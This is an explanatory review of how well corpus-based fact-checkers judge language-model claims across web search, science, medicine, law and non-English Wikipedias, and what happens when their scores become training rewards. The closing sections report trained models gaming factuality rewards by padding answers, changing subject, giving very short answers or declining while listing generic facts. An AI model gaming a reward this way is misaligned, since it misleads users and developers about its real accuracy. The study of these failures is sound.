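DeVerna and colleagues also examined which websites the models cited and found that the sites leaned strongly liberal, based on whether Democrats or Republicans had shared links to them on Twitter. This measure reflects a site's audience rather than the accuracy of its articles. The finding does show that a search engine selects from the web, and a checker's users have less control over that selection than over a fixed corpus.

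A search can also return inaccurate pages. One of the wrong verdicts in Xie and colleagues' study came from a page that gave the number of mammal species in the Amazon as more than 430, when the correct figure was 427. A judge might detect such an error if other search results contradict the page, but this can't happen when there is only one page on the subject, and contradictions seem to be uncommon. Song and colleagues' annotators found both supporting and contradicting results for only seven of 320 claims.

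### Pages that language models wrote

Fact-checking on the open web can become circular. If a model's false statement reaches a website and the checker later finds it there, the page looks like independent support, even though it may come from the same model or from another model trained on much the same text.

Measurements so far cover only parts of this risk. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs*, looked for signs of model-written text in Wikipedia. They had GPT-4o-mini revise articles, noted which words became more common, such as "crucial" and "additionally", and tracked those words through yearly copies of Wikipedia up to January 2025. They estimated the models' influence at about 1% in some categories, though the figure changed with the choice of words. The method can't distinguish an editor who used a chatbot to polish a paragraph from one who pasted in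 invented facts.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether rewriting damages a corpus. They asked models more than 1,800 multiple-choice questions based on news articles, with three retrieved passages for each question. Accuracy hardly changed when GPT-4o-mini had rewritten the articles, but it clearly fell when Gemini 1.5 Flash had. In one article, the French president questioned how Ukrainians were expected to protect Kharkiv. The rewritten version merged his statement with the British position, making it harder to tell who said what. Articles rewritten by the newer Gemini 3 caused less damage.

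These experiments used accurate articles that a model had reworded, so they don't measure how often a search returns a page that repeats the error being checked, which is more worrying for a fact-checker. Two encyclopedias show how this could happen. One is Grokipedia, which xAI produces with a language model. When Saeed and Razniewski checked its articles on the most-edited subjects against Wikipedia, the judge refuted 1.8% of the claims, compared with 0.8% for GPT-5-mini's articles. A web search that returns one of those Grokipedia pages could make a refuted claim appear supported.

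The other is LLMPEDIA itself. Saeed and Razniewski have published about a million of GPT-5-mini's articles as ordinary web pages, so a checker that searches for one of GPT-5-mini's claims might find GPT-5-mini's own article. The site carries a prominent warning that its articles may be false, but a judge that is given only a title and a short extract, as VeriScore's is, might not receive the warning. LLMPEDIA's own checker would skip both encyclopedias, because unlisted sites without one of the favoured endings score only 35.

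In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, the missing-support rule with Wikipedia caught all 100 false claims and wrongly flagged 252 true ones. Suppose that searching the web raises coverage of true claims from 80% to 90%, with recall still at 0.9, but also returns convincing pages that repeat five of the false claims. The checker would then wrongly flag 171 true claims and miss five false ones. Most users would probably accept this result, but they might not if the five were widely copied errors, which readers are most likely to have seen already and to believe.

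### Results that change

A Wikipedia snapshot stays the same, whereas search engines keep updating their indexes and rankings. Two runs of the same checker on the same answer can therefore retrieve different pages and produce different scores, so a change in score over time doesn't necessarily mean the model being tested has changed. LLMPEDIA's checker adds another source of variation because it uses whichever of four search services is available.

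Pages also disappear or move behind paywalls. Saving every page when it is retrieved partly solves this, since other researchers can then check the verdicts against the same text. Archiving pages later is less reliable, as AVeriTeC's missing pages show.

Coverage and recall are hard to separate on the web because nobody can list everything on it. After a failed search of Wikipedia, a researcher can in principle read the relevant pages to find out whether the evidence was there, whereas the only way to check the web is to search again.

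### What remains out of reach

Song and colleagues tried to settle by hand 15 of the claims that Google's results had left undecided. Two were too vague to check, including one about unnamed archaeologists who found Roman weapons on a hot afternoon. They confirmed one claim, about a piece of Google software, by opening the full web pages. For the other 12, they ran more Google searches and found only weak evidence against one, a claim that the chemical reactions in a battery slow down as it discharges.

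That is at most two settled claims out of 15. Google's first ten results had settled 58% of the original 320 claims, so the same success rate across all the undecided ones would raise that share to only about 63%. Fifteen claims are too few for a firm estimate, and present-day search agents may search more persistently than a person with a few minutes per claim. But the result suggests that checking the next page of results wouldn't settle most of the claims the first search leaves undecided.

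Some of these claims concern details that perhaps nobody has published. For example, GPT-4o wrote that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era began in 1868, and an extensive search found no evidence for or against this. If a model invents such a detail, searching the web won't expose it unless a source happens to contradict it.

Other claims make a connection that no single page states. One claim in the study was that winning a 1968 karate championship solidified Chuck Norris's reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. A checker could confirm the victory and the reputation separately and still have no evidence that the first strengthened the second. To settle such a claim, a judge would have to weigh many sources and draw its own conclusion. Claims like this are common in explanatory answers. In a sample of GPT-4's answers to everyday questions,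 claims averaged 12 words, compared with seven in the biographies that FActScore checks.

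## How well does the method work outside general knowledge in English?

Most of the tests so far used biographies or other general-knowledge claims in English, which Wikipedia covers unusually well. Min and colleagues tried FActScore on other material only once. They asked ChatGPT to summarise ten papers on natural language processing and checked the summaries against the ACL Anthology, an archive of papers in that field. The checker gave ChatGPT a score of 73.61%, while the researchers' own labels gave 66.20%, so the error was 7.41 points.

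Min and colleagues considered this error comparable to the errors on biographies, but ten summaries are too few to show much. If the checker had scored one summary 74 points too high and the other nine correctly, the average would have been just as far off. The archive also presumably contained all ten papers, so the trial didn't test coverage.

### Scientific claims

SciFact, the dataset of expert-written scientific claims, has only 5,183 abstracts to search. Wadden and colleagues deliberately included some distractors, abstracts of papers cited in a different paragraph of the same article. For a more realistic test in *SciFact-Open*, Wadden, Lo and colleagues (2022) enlarged the corpus to 500,000 biomedical abstracts and ran five checkers on 279 of the original claims. Each checker had to find the abstracts that supported or refuted each claim and label them correctly.

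| Checker | Reported evidence that was right: small / large corpus | Known evidence found: small / large corpus | F1: small / large corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerT5erini | 64.0% / 25.0% | 73.0% / 67.2% | 68.2 / 36.4 |
| ParagraphJoint | 75.8% / 54.7% | 63.5% / 46.5% | 69.1 / 50.3 |
| MultiVerS | 73.8% / 73.6% | 71.2% / 40.7% | 72.5 / 52.4 |
| MultiVerS, fewer irrelevant examples | 63.0% / 49.6% | 73.0% / 53.0% | 67.6 / 51.3 |
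| ARSJoint | 72.2% / 46.1% | 70.3% / 37.6% | 71.2 / 41.4 |

F1 fell by 16 to 32 points, and the main cause seems to have been the judges' errors. The retriever, BM25 followed by a reranker, still placed 187 of the 209 original evidence abstracts (89%) in its top 50 results. The judges accepted irrelevant abstracts as evidence or missed relevant ones, but rarely confused support with refutation.

Training affected which mistake each model made. VerT5erini was trained without added irrelevant abstracts, and three quarters of the evidence it reported from the large corpus was wrong. MultiVerS, which was trained on 20 irrelevant abstracts for every relevant one, stayed as precise as before but found far less of the evidence. These are small models from 2022 or earlier, and newer judges may do better. However, the judge that Pavlíček and colleagues tested in 2026 also gave too many firm verdicts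 when it had to search all of Wikipedia.

The exact scores depend on how the researchers collected the new evidence. Annotators read only the 732 claim-abstract pairs that four of the checkers were most confident about, and every other new pair counted as irrelevant. ARSJoint was not one of the four, which lowered its score. The annotators also saw only abstracts that the retriever had returned, so nobody knows how much new evidence the retriever missed.

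Coverage improved very unevenly. Although the corpus was almost a hundred times larger, the annotators found no new evidence on most of the claims, and half of the 251 new pieces of evidence concerned 14 claims. They found a lot of new evidence on the claim that genes partly determine obesity, but none on a claim about how inhibiting one enzyme affects mice with a particular tumour mutation. The corpus was sampled from about 6.5 million eligible papers, so searching the full literature would settle more claims, but highly specific claims may still have only one relevant paper.

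Scientific papers also break FActScore's assumption that the corpus doesn't contradict itself. Of the 81 claims with at least two pieces of evidence, 16 had both supporting and contradicting evidence. One abstract linked weight-loss surgery to more self-harm and mental disorders, while another reported fewer depressive symptoms and better self-esteem. If the retriever returns only one of them, even a perfect judge's verdict will depend on which one.

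Evidence and claims also differed in scope in 91 of 206 pairs that the annotators examined. One abstract reported that women with gynaecological cancer lived longer when treated at teaching centres. Under the dataset's rules, this finding supports the claim that teaching hospitals provide better care, because it supports a special case of that claim. A reader who sees only the word "supported" could easily think the evidence covers the whole claim.

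In their 2026 study, Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues removed most of the search problem by giving the retriever the right document. All the judges then received the same five sentences from it, but Qwen3 8B recognised 80% of the contradicted claims, while Llama 3.1 8B recognised 39% and Mistral 7B 27%. The judge was clearly the main limit for the two weaker models.

The researchers also tried giving a firm verdict only when a second model agreed, and otherwise leaving the claim undecided. The second model was a small classifier trained to tell whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. With Qwen3, this rule corrected 11 wrong verdicts but overturned 133 correct ones. All the contradicted claims came from SciFact and all the undecided ones from a clinical dataset, so differences between the datasets may have affected these results.

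### Health advice and clinical guidelines

In *Comparing Knowledge Sources for Open-Domain Scientific Claim Verification*, Vladika and Matthes (2024) kept the judge the same and compared three sources of evidence for checking health claims: 20.6 million abstracts from PubMed, the main database of biomedical papers; 6.6 million Wikipedia articles; and the short extracts that Google returns. They concluded that PubMed suits specialised research claims and Wikipedia suits everyday health questions. They also found that F1 with retrieved evidence came close to F1 with gold evidence.

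But their F1 measures how well the checker recognises supported claims, which are the majority in all four datasets. On HealthFC, a set of everyday health questions that medical experts had answered, a program that labelled every claim supported would score 76.4. The best checker with retrieved evidence scored 76.5. The precision and recall that Vladika and Matthes report, together with the number of claims of each kind, imply the following shares of refuted claims that the checker caught:

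| Dataset | Gold evidence | PubMed: BM25 / dense | Wikipedia: BM25 / dense | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 52% | 65% / 45% | 24% / 27% | 43% |
| PubMedQA (research questions) | 55% | 51% / 31% | 28% / 41% | 22% |
| HealthFC (everyday health) | 67% | 24% / 18% | 17% / 20% | 9% |
| CoVert (claims from Twitter) | 38% | 21% / 26% | 10% / 29% | 36% |

On everyday health claims, the judge caught two thirds of the false ones with gold evidence, but at most a quarter with evidence from any retriever. Some of this gap could be due to poor coverage or recall, but the published examples show that a search can also return relevant but weak evidence. For the claim that regular vitamin C prevents colds, PubMed returned an abstract suggesting that patients try it to see whether it helps them, and the judge labelled the claim supported. Wikipedia returned a summary of a systematic review that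 had found no preventive effect, and the judge correctly labelled the claim refuted.

Something similar happened with ginkgo as a treatment for tinnitus, where PubMed returned a 1998 abstract and Wikipedia cited later reviews. A larger, more specialised corpus can therefore produce worse verdicts if it mixes individual studies with the reviews that supersede them. Vladika and Matthes left out undecided claims, so their results can't show how often each corpus had no evidence. They also used a small classifier as the judge, without training it on these datasets, and a modern language model might weigh the evidence better.

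*MedScore* (2025) describes a checker for conversational medical answers that can judge claims against a model's own memory, a medical corpus, or a reference corpus chosen for the purpose.

Clinical guidelines are an obvious candidate for such a reference corpus because experts have already weighed the individual studies. In September 2026, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes in this role in *Verifiable by Construction*. Fourteen models answered 222 questions and had to attach word-for-word quotes from the guidelines to their claims. A judge then read each claim with only its quotes. Every question came from a particular section of a guideline, so the corpus was nearly guaranteed to cover it.

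The share of claims fully supported by their quotes ranged from 13% for GPT-4.1-mini to 78% for GPT-5-mini. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quote to 98% of its claims, but the quotes fully supported only 37% and partly supported most of the others. For example, Opus 5 advised low-dose aspirin from the 12th week of pregnancy to reduce the risk of pre-eclampsia, but the attached quote gave only the dose and the purpose, not the week.

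In most cases, the missing details were in the guidelines. Another model searched the sections that Opus 5 had read and found full support for 316 of the 414 failed claims. A checker that followed the missing-support rule and read only the attached quotes would have flagged all 414. Opus 5 wrote longer claims than some other models, so its quotes had more to support, but it scored below GPT-5.4 even on claims of similar length.

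The study also compared ways of finding the section each question was based on, and the simplest methods did worst. BM25 included that section in its top five results for 72.5% of questions, and dense retrieval did so for 79.7%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a language model that chose sections by reading a one- or two-sentence summary of each, included it for 91.9% while returning only about four sections. These figures may slightly understate accuracy, because another section could sometimes answer the question equally well.

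Zhang and colleagues caution that a fully supported claim can still be clinically wrong, for example if the guideline is out of date. They also expect worse results on real questions, because the guidelines won't always contain the answer.

### Spoken claims about the law

*CLAIMGATE* (Forcha, Kaje Kusumadhara and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker that compares what people say during a traffic stop with the law. Its corpus contains 5,742 subsections of Florida and Texas statutes and 22 summaries of federal court decisions. A language model with seven billion parameters restates the claim, quotes one of the retrieved rules, and judges whether the two match. A program then turns that judgment into a verdict.

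The researchers tested the checker on 141 claims that they had written in a spoken style and not used during development. It labelled 113 of them (80.1%) correctly.

| Correct label | Claims | Labelled correctly | Left undecided by mistake | Given the opposite verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 66 | 58 | 7 | 1 |
| Contradicted | 59 | 39 | 16 | 4 |
| Outside the corpus | 16 | 16 | – | – |

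Retrieval failed more often than any other part. The retriever found a relevant rule for 105 of the 125 claims that had one, and it had missed the rule for 13 of the 23 claims wrongly left undecided. But better retrieval alone would have fixed only some of the errors. When the researchers always gave the judge the right rule, accuracy rose to just 85.8%.

Using BM25 alone lowered accuracy by 14 points. On a separate set of 67 claims, dense retrieval found the right section in its top five results for 92.5%, compared with 50.7% for BM25. Much of the gap is probably because people use different words than statutes do. For example, the claim "you can't arrest me over a seatbelt ticket" may share few words with the rule that decides it.

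Legal text caused two other difficulties that matter less in biographies. The same sentence can be true in one state and false in another, so the checker searches only the law of the state where the stop takes place. Without that filter, the right section appeared in the top five results for 79.1% of claims, down from 92.5%. A rule can also depend on a definition elsewhere in its section. When the judge received only the 75-word passage that matched the claim, it gave the opposite verdict 15 times instead of five.

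This judge recognised all 16 claims outside the corpus, a better result than Pavlíček and colleagues' judge achieved on undecided claims about Wikipedia subjects. Requiring the judge to quote a matching rule may have helped. But with only 16 claims, the true success rate could be as low as about 80%, and the researchers wrote the claims themselves. The judge also gave verdicts on six of 50 lines that contained no factual claim. For example, it labelled "license and registration please" as supported, citing a registration statute.

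### Thin Wikipedias in other languages

Wikipedia, FActScore's usual corpus, is much weaker in some languages than in others. In *An Analysis of Multilingual FActScore*, Vu, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Pro write biographies in Spanish, Arabic and Bengali. Native speakers checked the claims about a sample of 32 people in each language, first against the whole web and then against the person's Wikipedia page in that language. The next table shows the share of Gemini's claims that each source supported.

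| Who checked, and against what | Spanish | Arabic | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, whole web | 82.9% | 69.2% | 82.0% |
| People, one Wikipedia page | 75.3% | 60.9% | 57.8% |
| Automatic checker, eight passages from the page | 63.3% | 56.4% | 43.8% |

The difference between the first two rows is due to gaps in coverage, and the difference between the last two is due to errors in retrieval and judging. In Bengali, gaps in coverage lowered the score by 24 points, and errors in retrieval and judging lowered it by another 14. In Spanish, coverage gaps lowered it by 8 points, and retrieval and judging errors by another 12.

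The distortion was larger for GPT-4, the more accurate model. People found support on the web for 97.5% of its Bengali claims, but the Wikipedia pages supported only 61.2%, so someone relying on those pages would conclude that nearly two in five claims were wrong.

In a larger set of biographies, letting annotators search all of the same Wikipedia raised scores by only about three points on average. English Wikipedia was a better source than Bengali Wikipedia even for people from the region, although it covered them less well than it covered international figures.

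Vu and colleagues then tried three remedies, using Gemini Pro as the judge each time. Their results for Gemini's claims imply the following rates of wrong flags on true claims and correct flags on false ones:

| Evidence | Spanish: true claims flagged / false claims caught | Arabic: true claims flagged / false claims caught | Bengali: true claims flagged / false claims caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight Wikipedia passages | 27% / 82% | 25% / 85% | 47% / 97% |
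| 20 Wikipedia passages | 23% / 80% | 21% / 82% | 37% / 96% |
| Google searches | 11% / 55% | 12% / 63% | 12% / 81% |
| Wikipedia passages and text written by GPT-4 | 12% / 67% | 16% / 82% | 29% / 93% |

Web search did the most to correct the score in Bengali, where it reduced wrong flags from 47% to 12%. With web search, the checker also missed more false claims in all three languages. Without it, the checker had caught 97% of false Bengali claims, partly because it flagged more than half of all claims.

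Text written by GPT-4 worked surprisingly well given that nobody had checked it. In Arabic, it reduced wrong flags by about a third and barely changed the share of false claims caught. It was less useful in Bengali, probably because GPT-4 had less information in that language or about the people covered.

The approach becomes circular when GPT-4 supplies the evidence for its own claims. The checker accepted about 30% of GPT-4's false Spanish claims when it used only Wikipedia passages, and nearly 80% when it also used text from GPT-4. Fewer than 3% of GPT-4's Spanish claims were false, so these percentages come from few examples, but the increase is what we would expect if GPT-4 repeated its own mistakes.

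Other parts of the checker also did worse in Bengali. Recall in the top five results fell from 67.7% in English to 51.2% in Bengali with one multilingual embedding model, but only from 67.0% to 61.8% with BM25. GPT-3.5 made 0.58 errors per sentence when splitting Bengali text into claims, compared with 0.25 in Spanish. GPT-4 made far fewer errors, and current models probably do even better, but a stronger model doesn't fix Bengali Wikipedia's limited coverage.

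Another option is to translate the query and search English Wikipedia. Kobus, Lancelot and colleagues (2025) did this for a competition to mark the false parts of answers, described in *ATLANTIS at SemEval-2025 Task 3*. On a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards ranking the right articles highly, their retriever scored 0.81 for English questions, 0.70 for Spanish, 0.63 for German and 0.62 for French. Translation errors may explain part of the difference, and some relevant articles had no English version. Still, the retrieved English text helped the judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, mark false passages more accurately in all four languages.

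### Claims that no public corpus can settle

Some claims have no evidence in any public corpus. For these claims, both $k$ and $k'$ are zero, so the contradiction rule catches no false claims and the missing-support rule flags every true one.

Gaps in the coverage of recent events are usually temporary. Min and colleagues suggest using a corpus of news articles, which would work if someone keeps it up to date. The judge's memory is a poor substitute. When Forcha and colleagues tested their checker on 148 claims about allergies, the judge working from memory gave the opposite verdict on 20 of them. Most of these were true claims about recent guidance, such as a 2023 change in American advice on flu vaccines for people with egg allergies. With 280 passages from official sources, the number fell to five.

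For private documents, the owner can supply the corpus. Wikipedia has no evidence about the notice period in someone's employment contract, but the contract settles it. Coverage can be better than for public facts, because a signed contract or a staff list may be complete, in which case a claim's absence from it is evidence against the claim. Privacy is harder to manage, since searching the web for a confidential claim reveals it to the search company. Forcha and colleagues avoided this by running their entire checker on one desktop computer, where a verdict took about two seconds.

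A corpus may lack local facts even when they are public. The traffic-stop corpus doesn't include town ordinances, so the checker can't verify or refute a claim about a town's own rules until someone adds them. Personal facts may have no written source. If a chatbot reminds a user that her sister dislikes coriander, only the user or her sister can confirm it. A checker should leave such claims out of the score, as VeriScore does.

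Answers that depend on calculation, reasoning or code need a different kind of check. As early as 2023, the FELM benchmark covered mathematics and reasoning as well as general knowledge. Xie and colleagues used its general-knowledge claims in their comparison.

Suppose a model writes that a town losing 3% of its residents each year will have half as many in about 23 years. A corpus might confirm the 3% rate, but it probably has no page that gives the 23-year figure. A program can calculate that figure, since $0.97^{23}\approx 0.50$. Similarly, documentation can confirm what a standard function does, but someone has to run a newly written program to find out whether it works.

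Reasoning is harder to check because a conclusion can fail to follow even when the corpus supports every step. For example, a corpus may support the claims that a drug lowers blood pressure and that high blood pressure causes strokes, but these don't establish that the drug prevents strokes, which would take a trial. If the checker splits the answer into separate claims and loses the word "therefore", it won't detect the missing support for the inference.

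Judges can also fail at simple comparisons. The judge in the traffic-stop study accepted the claim that the speed limit in a Texas alley is 30 miles per hour, although it had just quoted a rule setting the limit at 15. Forcha and colleagues point out that a short program comparing the two numbers would have caught the mistake.

### Testing the method in a new field

These results vary too much to predict how a checker will do elsewhere from its score on biographies. A user can test its parts separately on claims from the answers it will have to judge. An expert first searches the corpus by hand for evidence on each claim, which measures coverage. Running the retriever on the claims the expert could settle measures recall. Giving the judge the expert's evidence shows how well it uses the right evidence, and giving it the claims the corpus can't settle shows whether it leaves them undecided.

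A user needs separate coverage figures for true and false claims, and the figure for false claims takes a lot of work to obtain. If 5% of a model's claims are false, the user would have to check about 2,000 claims to find 100 false ones. Planting errors in correct text takes less work, but a planted error usually replaces a fact that the corpus states, so a test based on planted errors would overestimate how often the corpus contradicts the mistakes that models actually make.

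The expert should also note how often sources disagree, whether a rule depends on a place or date, and how much surrounding text is needed to understand a passage. Each of these factors affected results in at least one of the fields above, and their remedies differ. For instance, a filter can keep Texas law out of a Florida case, but it can't show which of two conflicting medical studies is right.

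The test sample should include whole answers or conversations as well as extracted claims, because the step that finds claims can fail too. In the traffic-stop checker, a small classifier picks out speech that contains a claim worth checking. When Forcha and colleagues moved the system to medical visits, the retriever and judge worked with almost no changes, but the classifier recognised only 57% of the allergy claims, so the other 43% would never have reached the judge.

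## What happens when support in a corpus becomes a score or a training reward?

Developers who compare models, or train them to be more accurate, usually turn a checker's verdicts into one number per answer. That number depends on both the model's accuracy and how much the corpus contains about what the model wrote.

### How the choice of subjects changes a score

A comparison in *LLMPEDIA* gives an idea of how large the second effect can be. Saeed and Razniewski had GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B each write an encyclopedia from memory, starting from Vannevar Bush. They compared the first 120,000 subjects from each model, and only 7.3% of all the subjects appeared in all three encyclopedias. The table compares 1,000 of these shared subjects with 1,000 of each model's own. Precision is the share of claims that Wikipedia supports, out of those it either supports or contradicts.

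| Model | Subjects with a page: shared / own | Claims supported: shared / own | Precision: shared / own |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 94.0% / 72.4% | 88.6% / 78.6% | 98.5% / 97.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 94.0% / 70.6% | 85.8% / 77.6% | 96.1% / 95.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94.0% / 72.4% | 79.1% / 64.5% | 95.2% / 94.1% |

GPT-5-mini has the highest supported share and Llama the lowest on both sets of subjects. But Llama's share on the shared subjects is slightly higher than GPT-5-mini's on its own subjects, so a comparison that let each model pick its subjects could have ranked Llama above GPT-5-mini.

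The last two columns cover only subjects with a Wikipedia page. If we count all claims about the other subjects as undecided and assume that every article contributes equally, GPT-5-mini's supported share falls from 83% on shared subjects to 57% on its own subjects, and Llama's falls from 74% to 47%.

### Precision and the share supported

Let $n_s$, $n_r$ and $n_u$ be the numbers of supported, refuted and undecided claims. Then

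$$\text{precision}=\frac{n_s}{n_s+n_r},\qquad \text{share supported}=\frac{n_s}{n_s+n_r+n_u}.$$

The share of claims supported is therefore precision multiplied by the share that the corpus settles. The table implies that Wikipedia settled about 90% of GPT-5-mini's claims on shared subjects and 80% on the model's own subjects. For Llama, the figures are 83% and 69%. Nearly all of the drop in supported claims comes from the drop in the share settled.

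The share supported measures how much of a text a reader could confirm from the corpus. Precision measures how often the corpus agrees with a claim when it settles it. Neither is the share of claims that are true. If a share $f$ of the claims is false, and the retriever and judge are perfect, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{(1-f)\,k'}{(1-f)\,k'+f\,k},$$

where $k'$ is coverage of true claims and $k$ is coverage of false ones. This equals $1-f$ only when the two are the same. With $f=0.2$, $k'=0.8$ and $k=0.1$, precision would still be 97%. Like the flat refuted share farther from Bush, the steady precision in the table is therefore no proof of steady accuracy.

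A model can also raise both measures without learning anything. Suppose an answer has 24 supported claims, two refuted claims and 14 undecided ones. The share of claims supported is 60%, and precision is 92%. Deleting the 14 undecided claims, some of which may be true, raises the share supported to 92% and leaves precision unchanged. Deleting the two refuted claims as well raises both to 100%. Writing about a better-documented person has a similar effect.

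Amatya and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with five published methods for improving factual accuracy. The model trained with one of them, FAITH, had the highest share of supported claims on biographies, 37% compared with 35% for the untrained model, but it averaged 0.6 claims per biography, compared with about 28 for the untrained model. Most papers on training call the share of supported claims "precision", so their figures are easy to confuse with the precision in *LLMPEDIA*.

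### What each kind of reward teaches

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a prompt, a reward function scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. If the reward is the share of supported claims, adding a claim raises the reward on average only if the claim's chance of being marked supported is higher than the answer's current share. That chance is $p\,k'r'j'$, where $p$ is the probability that the claim is true and $r'$ and $j'$ are again the retriever's and judge's success rates for true claims.

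For an obscure person, $k'r'j'$ might be 0.3. Stating a fact about that person, even one certain to be true, would then lower the model's expected reward unless fewer than 30% of its other claims had support. Used as a training signal, the missing-support rule therefore teaches the model to leave out true statements that the corpus doesn't cover.

A reward based on the contradiction rule doesn't penalise those statements. But it penalises a false claim only with probability $krj$, so training strongly discourages wrong birth dates but hardly affects invented hobbies. It also gives the model no incentive to make any claims, because an empty answer contradicts nothing.

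### Early training on FActScore

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, used FActScore to rank pairs of answers to the same prompt, then trained seven-billion-parameter Llama models to favour the higher-ranked answer. Llama 2's biographies averaged 17.1 supported and 2.0 unsupported claims after this training, compared with 12.2 and 5.2 after ordinary fine-tuning.

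Human checkers also found large gains, rating 58% of the claims in Llama 1's biographies correct before this training and 85% after it. However, Tian and colleagues told them which Wikipedia article to use, so the human check had the same gaps in coverage as the reward. All 355 people and 200 medical conditions in the study had Wikipedia pages, because FActScore needs one. The study therefore can't show how the training affects answers about subjects without a page. Tian and colleagues name the need for good reference texts as a key limitation.

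Another reward in the same study uses no corpus. It scores each claim by how often the model gives the same answer when asked about that fact 20 times. On Llama 2's biographies, this reward reduced unsupported claims to 2.1, almost as far as the FActScore reward did, but supported claims also fell slightly, to 11.3. The FActScore reward may have drawn out more of what the model knew, or it may have taught the model which kinds of facts Wikipedia biographies contain, and the counts fit both explanations.

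### Rewarding supported claims

Tian and colleagues scored their answers once, before training. Scoring new answers throughout training was impractical at first, because VeriScore took about two minutes per answer. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, reduced this to under five seconds by running its steps in parallel. They gave Llama-3.1-8B the reward

$$\frac{S}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+S)+\mu\,\mathbb{1}[\text{better than a reference answer}],$$

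where $S$ of the answer's $T$ claims have support in web search results. The second term rewards detail. For the third, a language model compares the answer with one from the untrained model. The table shows averages over six sets of questions. GPT-4o chose between the trained and untrained models' answers for the last column.

| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Answers preferred to the untrained model's |
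|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Support | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Support and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Support and comparison | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The reward for support and detail produced the highest factual scores, but the answers were the worst. The model had learned to add general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. When asked who Leon Wildes is, an early version replied that he is an immigration attorney and then listed correct facts about immigration law, in effect switching to a better-documented subject. The comparison term largely prevented this, though it led to slightly fewer supported claims.

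The increase from 45% to 68% is still hard to interpret. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used VeriScore for both training and the final test, though with different models inside it, and no people checked the results. The score could have risen because the model made fewer errors, or because it had learned to prefer facts that many web pages support.

### Penalising only contradictions

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, chose the opposite rule. An answer earns 0 if the judge finds that it contradicts the retrieved passages and 1 otherwise, so "I don't know" earns 1. To save time, they collected up to ten web pages for each training prompt in advance and dropped prompts with fewer than three pages.

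Training the reasoning model Qwen3-8B with the contradiction reward reduced unsupported claims in its biographies from 76% to 46%. Training it with VeriScore reduced them to 52%, but also lowered the model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, from 54.7 to 42.2. With the contradiction reward, the AlpacaEval score was 53.9.

With the contradiction reward, claims per biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while supported claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. The model therefore dropped about 16 unsupported claims per biography, even though the reward never penalised missing support. This seems to conflict with the prediction that fabricated claims go unpunished when the corpus doesn't cover them.

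The all-or-nothing scoring probably explains it. Suppose the passages contradict one in ten of the unsupported claims. An answer with 21 such claims then has an 11% chance of containing no contradicted claim, and an answer with five has a 59% chance. The model can't predict which claims the passages will contradict, so it does better by dropping doubtful claims in general. If the passages contradicted only one in a hundred, the chances would be 81% and 95%, and dropping claims would help much less. Contradictions are most likely to be this rare on thinly covered subjects, and Chen, Asai and colleagues removed many of those subjects from training by dropping prompts with few documents.

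The test counted any claim without retrieved support as incorrect, so some of the 16 dropped claims reported as incorrect may have been true.

Models also gamed this kind of reward. When the researchers weakened the penalty for drifting from the original model, the model wrote very short answers. When they replaced the all-or-nothing score with the share of claims that nothing contradicted, the model padded its answers with correct but less relevant statements.

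### Repeating the results

Later studies found smaller gains. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, trained several models with each reward and scored them with VeriScore's F1, which combines the share of claims that are supported with the number of supported claims. Llama-3.1-8B's average score over five sets of questions rose from 61.5 to about 68 with either reward. Qwen3-8B's average went from 65.6 to 65.2 with the VeriScore reward and to 65.8 with the contradiction reward.

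The retrained Qwen3-8B apparently behaved differently, because its F1 would have risen clearly if it had again dropped half its claims and kept the supported ones. Luo and colleagues used these rewards as baselines for their own method, and may have tuned them less carefully than the rewards' inventors did.

Amatya and colleagues found almost no benefit from any of their five methods, including the one by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues. They ran that method for about a tenth of the original training steps, so their result is weak evidence against the published gains. It is better evidence that a model can game the reward. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one trained model replied that it had no information about him and described what garden designers do. This answer scored 0.93 out of 1 on the factual part of the reward.

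Two of the researchers also tested VeriScore by labelling 300 claims using the kind of search results it reads. Where the two agreed with each other, their labels matched 97% of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections. A reward built on these verdicts would seldom credit an unsupported claim, but it would often penalise a claim that the search results support.

### Treating silence as neutral

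A reward can also be neutral when evidence is missing. In *EvidenceRL*, Tamo, Lu and colleagues (2026) train models on heart diagnoses and bar-exam questions. Part of the reward is the probability that a passage implies the model's reasoning, minus the probability that the passage contradicts that reasoning. A passage that does neither scores about zero. The rest of the reward depends mainly on whether the answer is right.

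On the legal questions, the share of Llama-3.1-8B's correct answers that the evidence clearly supported rose from 33% to 68%. These tasks come with patient records or legal passages, so coverage is much better than it would be for open-ended biographies.

Models that search before they answer have a related problem. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, point out that the usual training rewards correct answers but doesn't penalise made-up ones when the search fails, so the model loses nothing by guessing. Rewarding the model for declining to answer in such cases raised the precision of its answers by up to 10.3 percentage points, but slightly reduced the number it got right.

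### Reporting the verdicts

Separating supported, refuted and undecided claims helps show why a score changed. GPT-5-mini's share of unsupported claims rose from 11.4% on shared subjects to 21.4% on its own subjects. With only two labels, supported and unsupported, the model would seem almost twice as error-prone on its own subjects. But the precision figures imply that refuted claims rose only from about 1.3% to 1.8%, and that undecided claims made up the rest of the increase.

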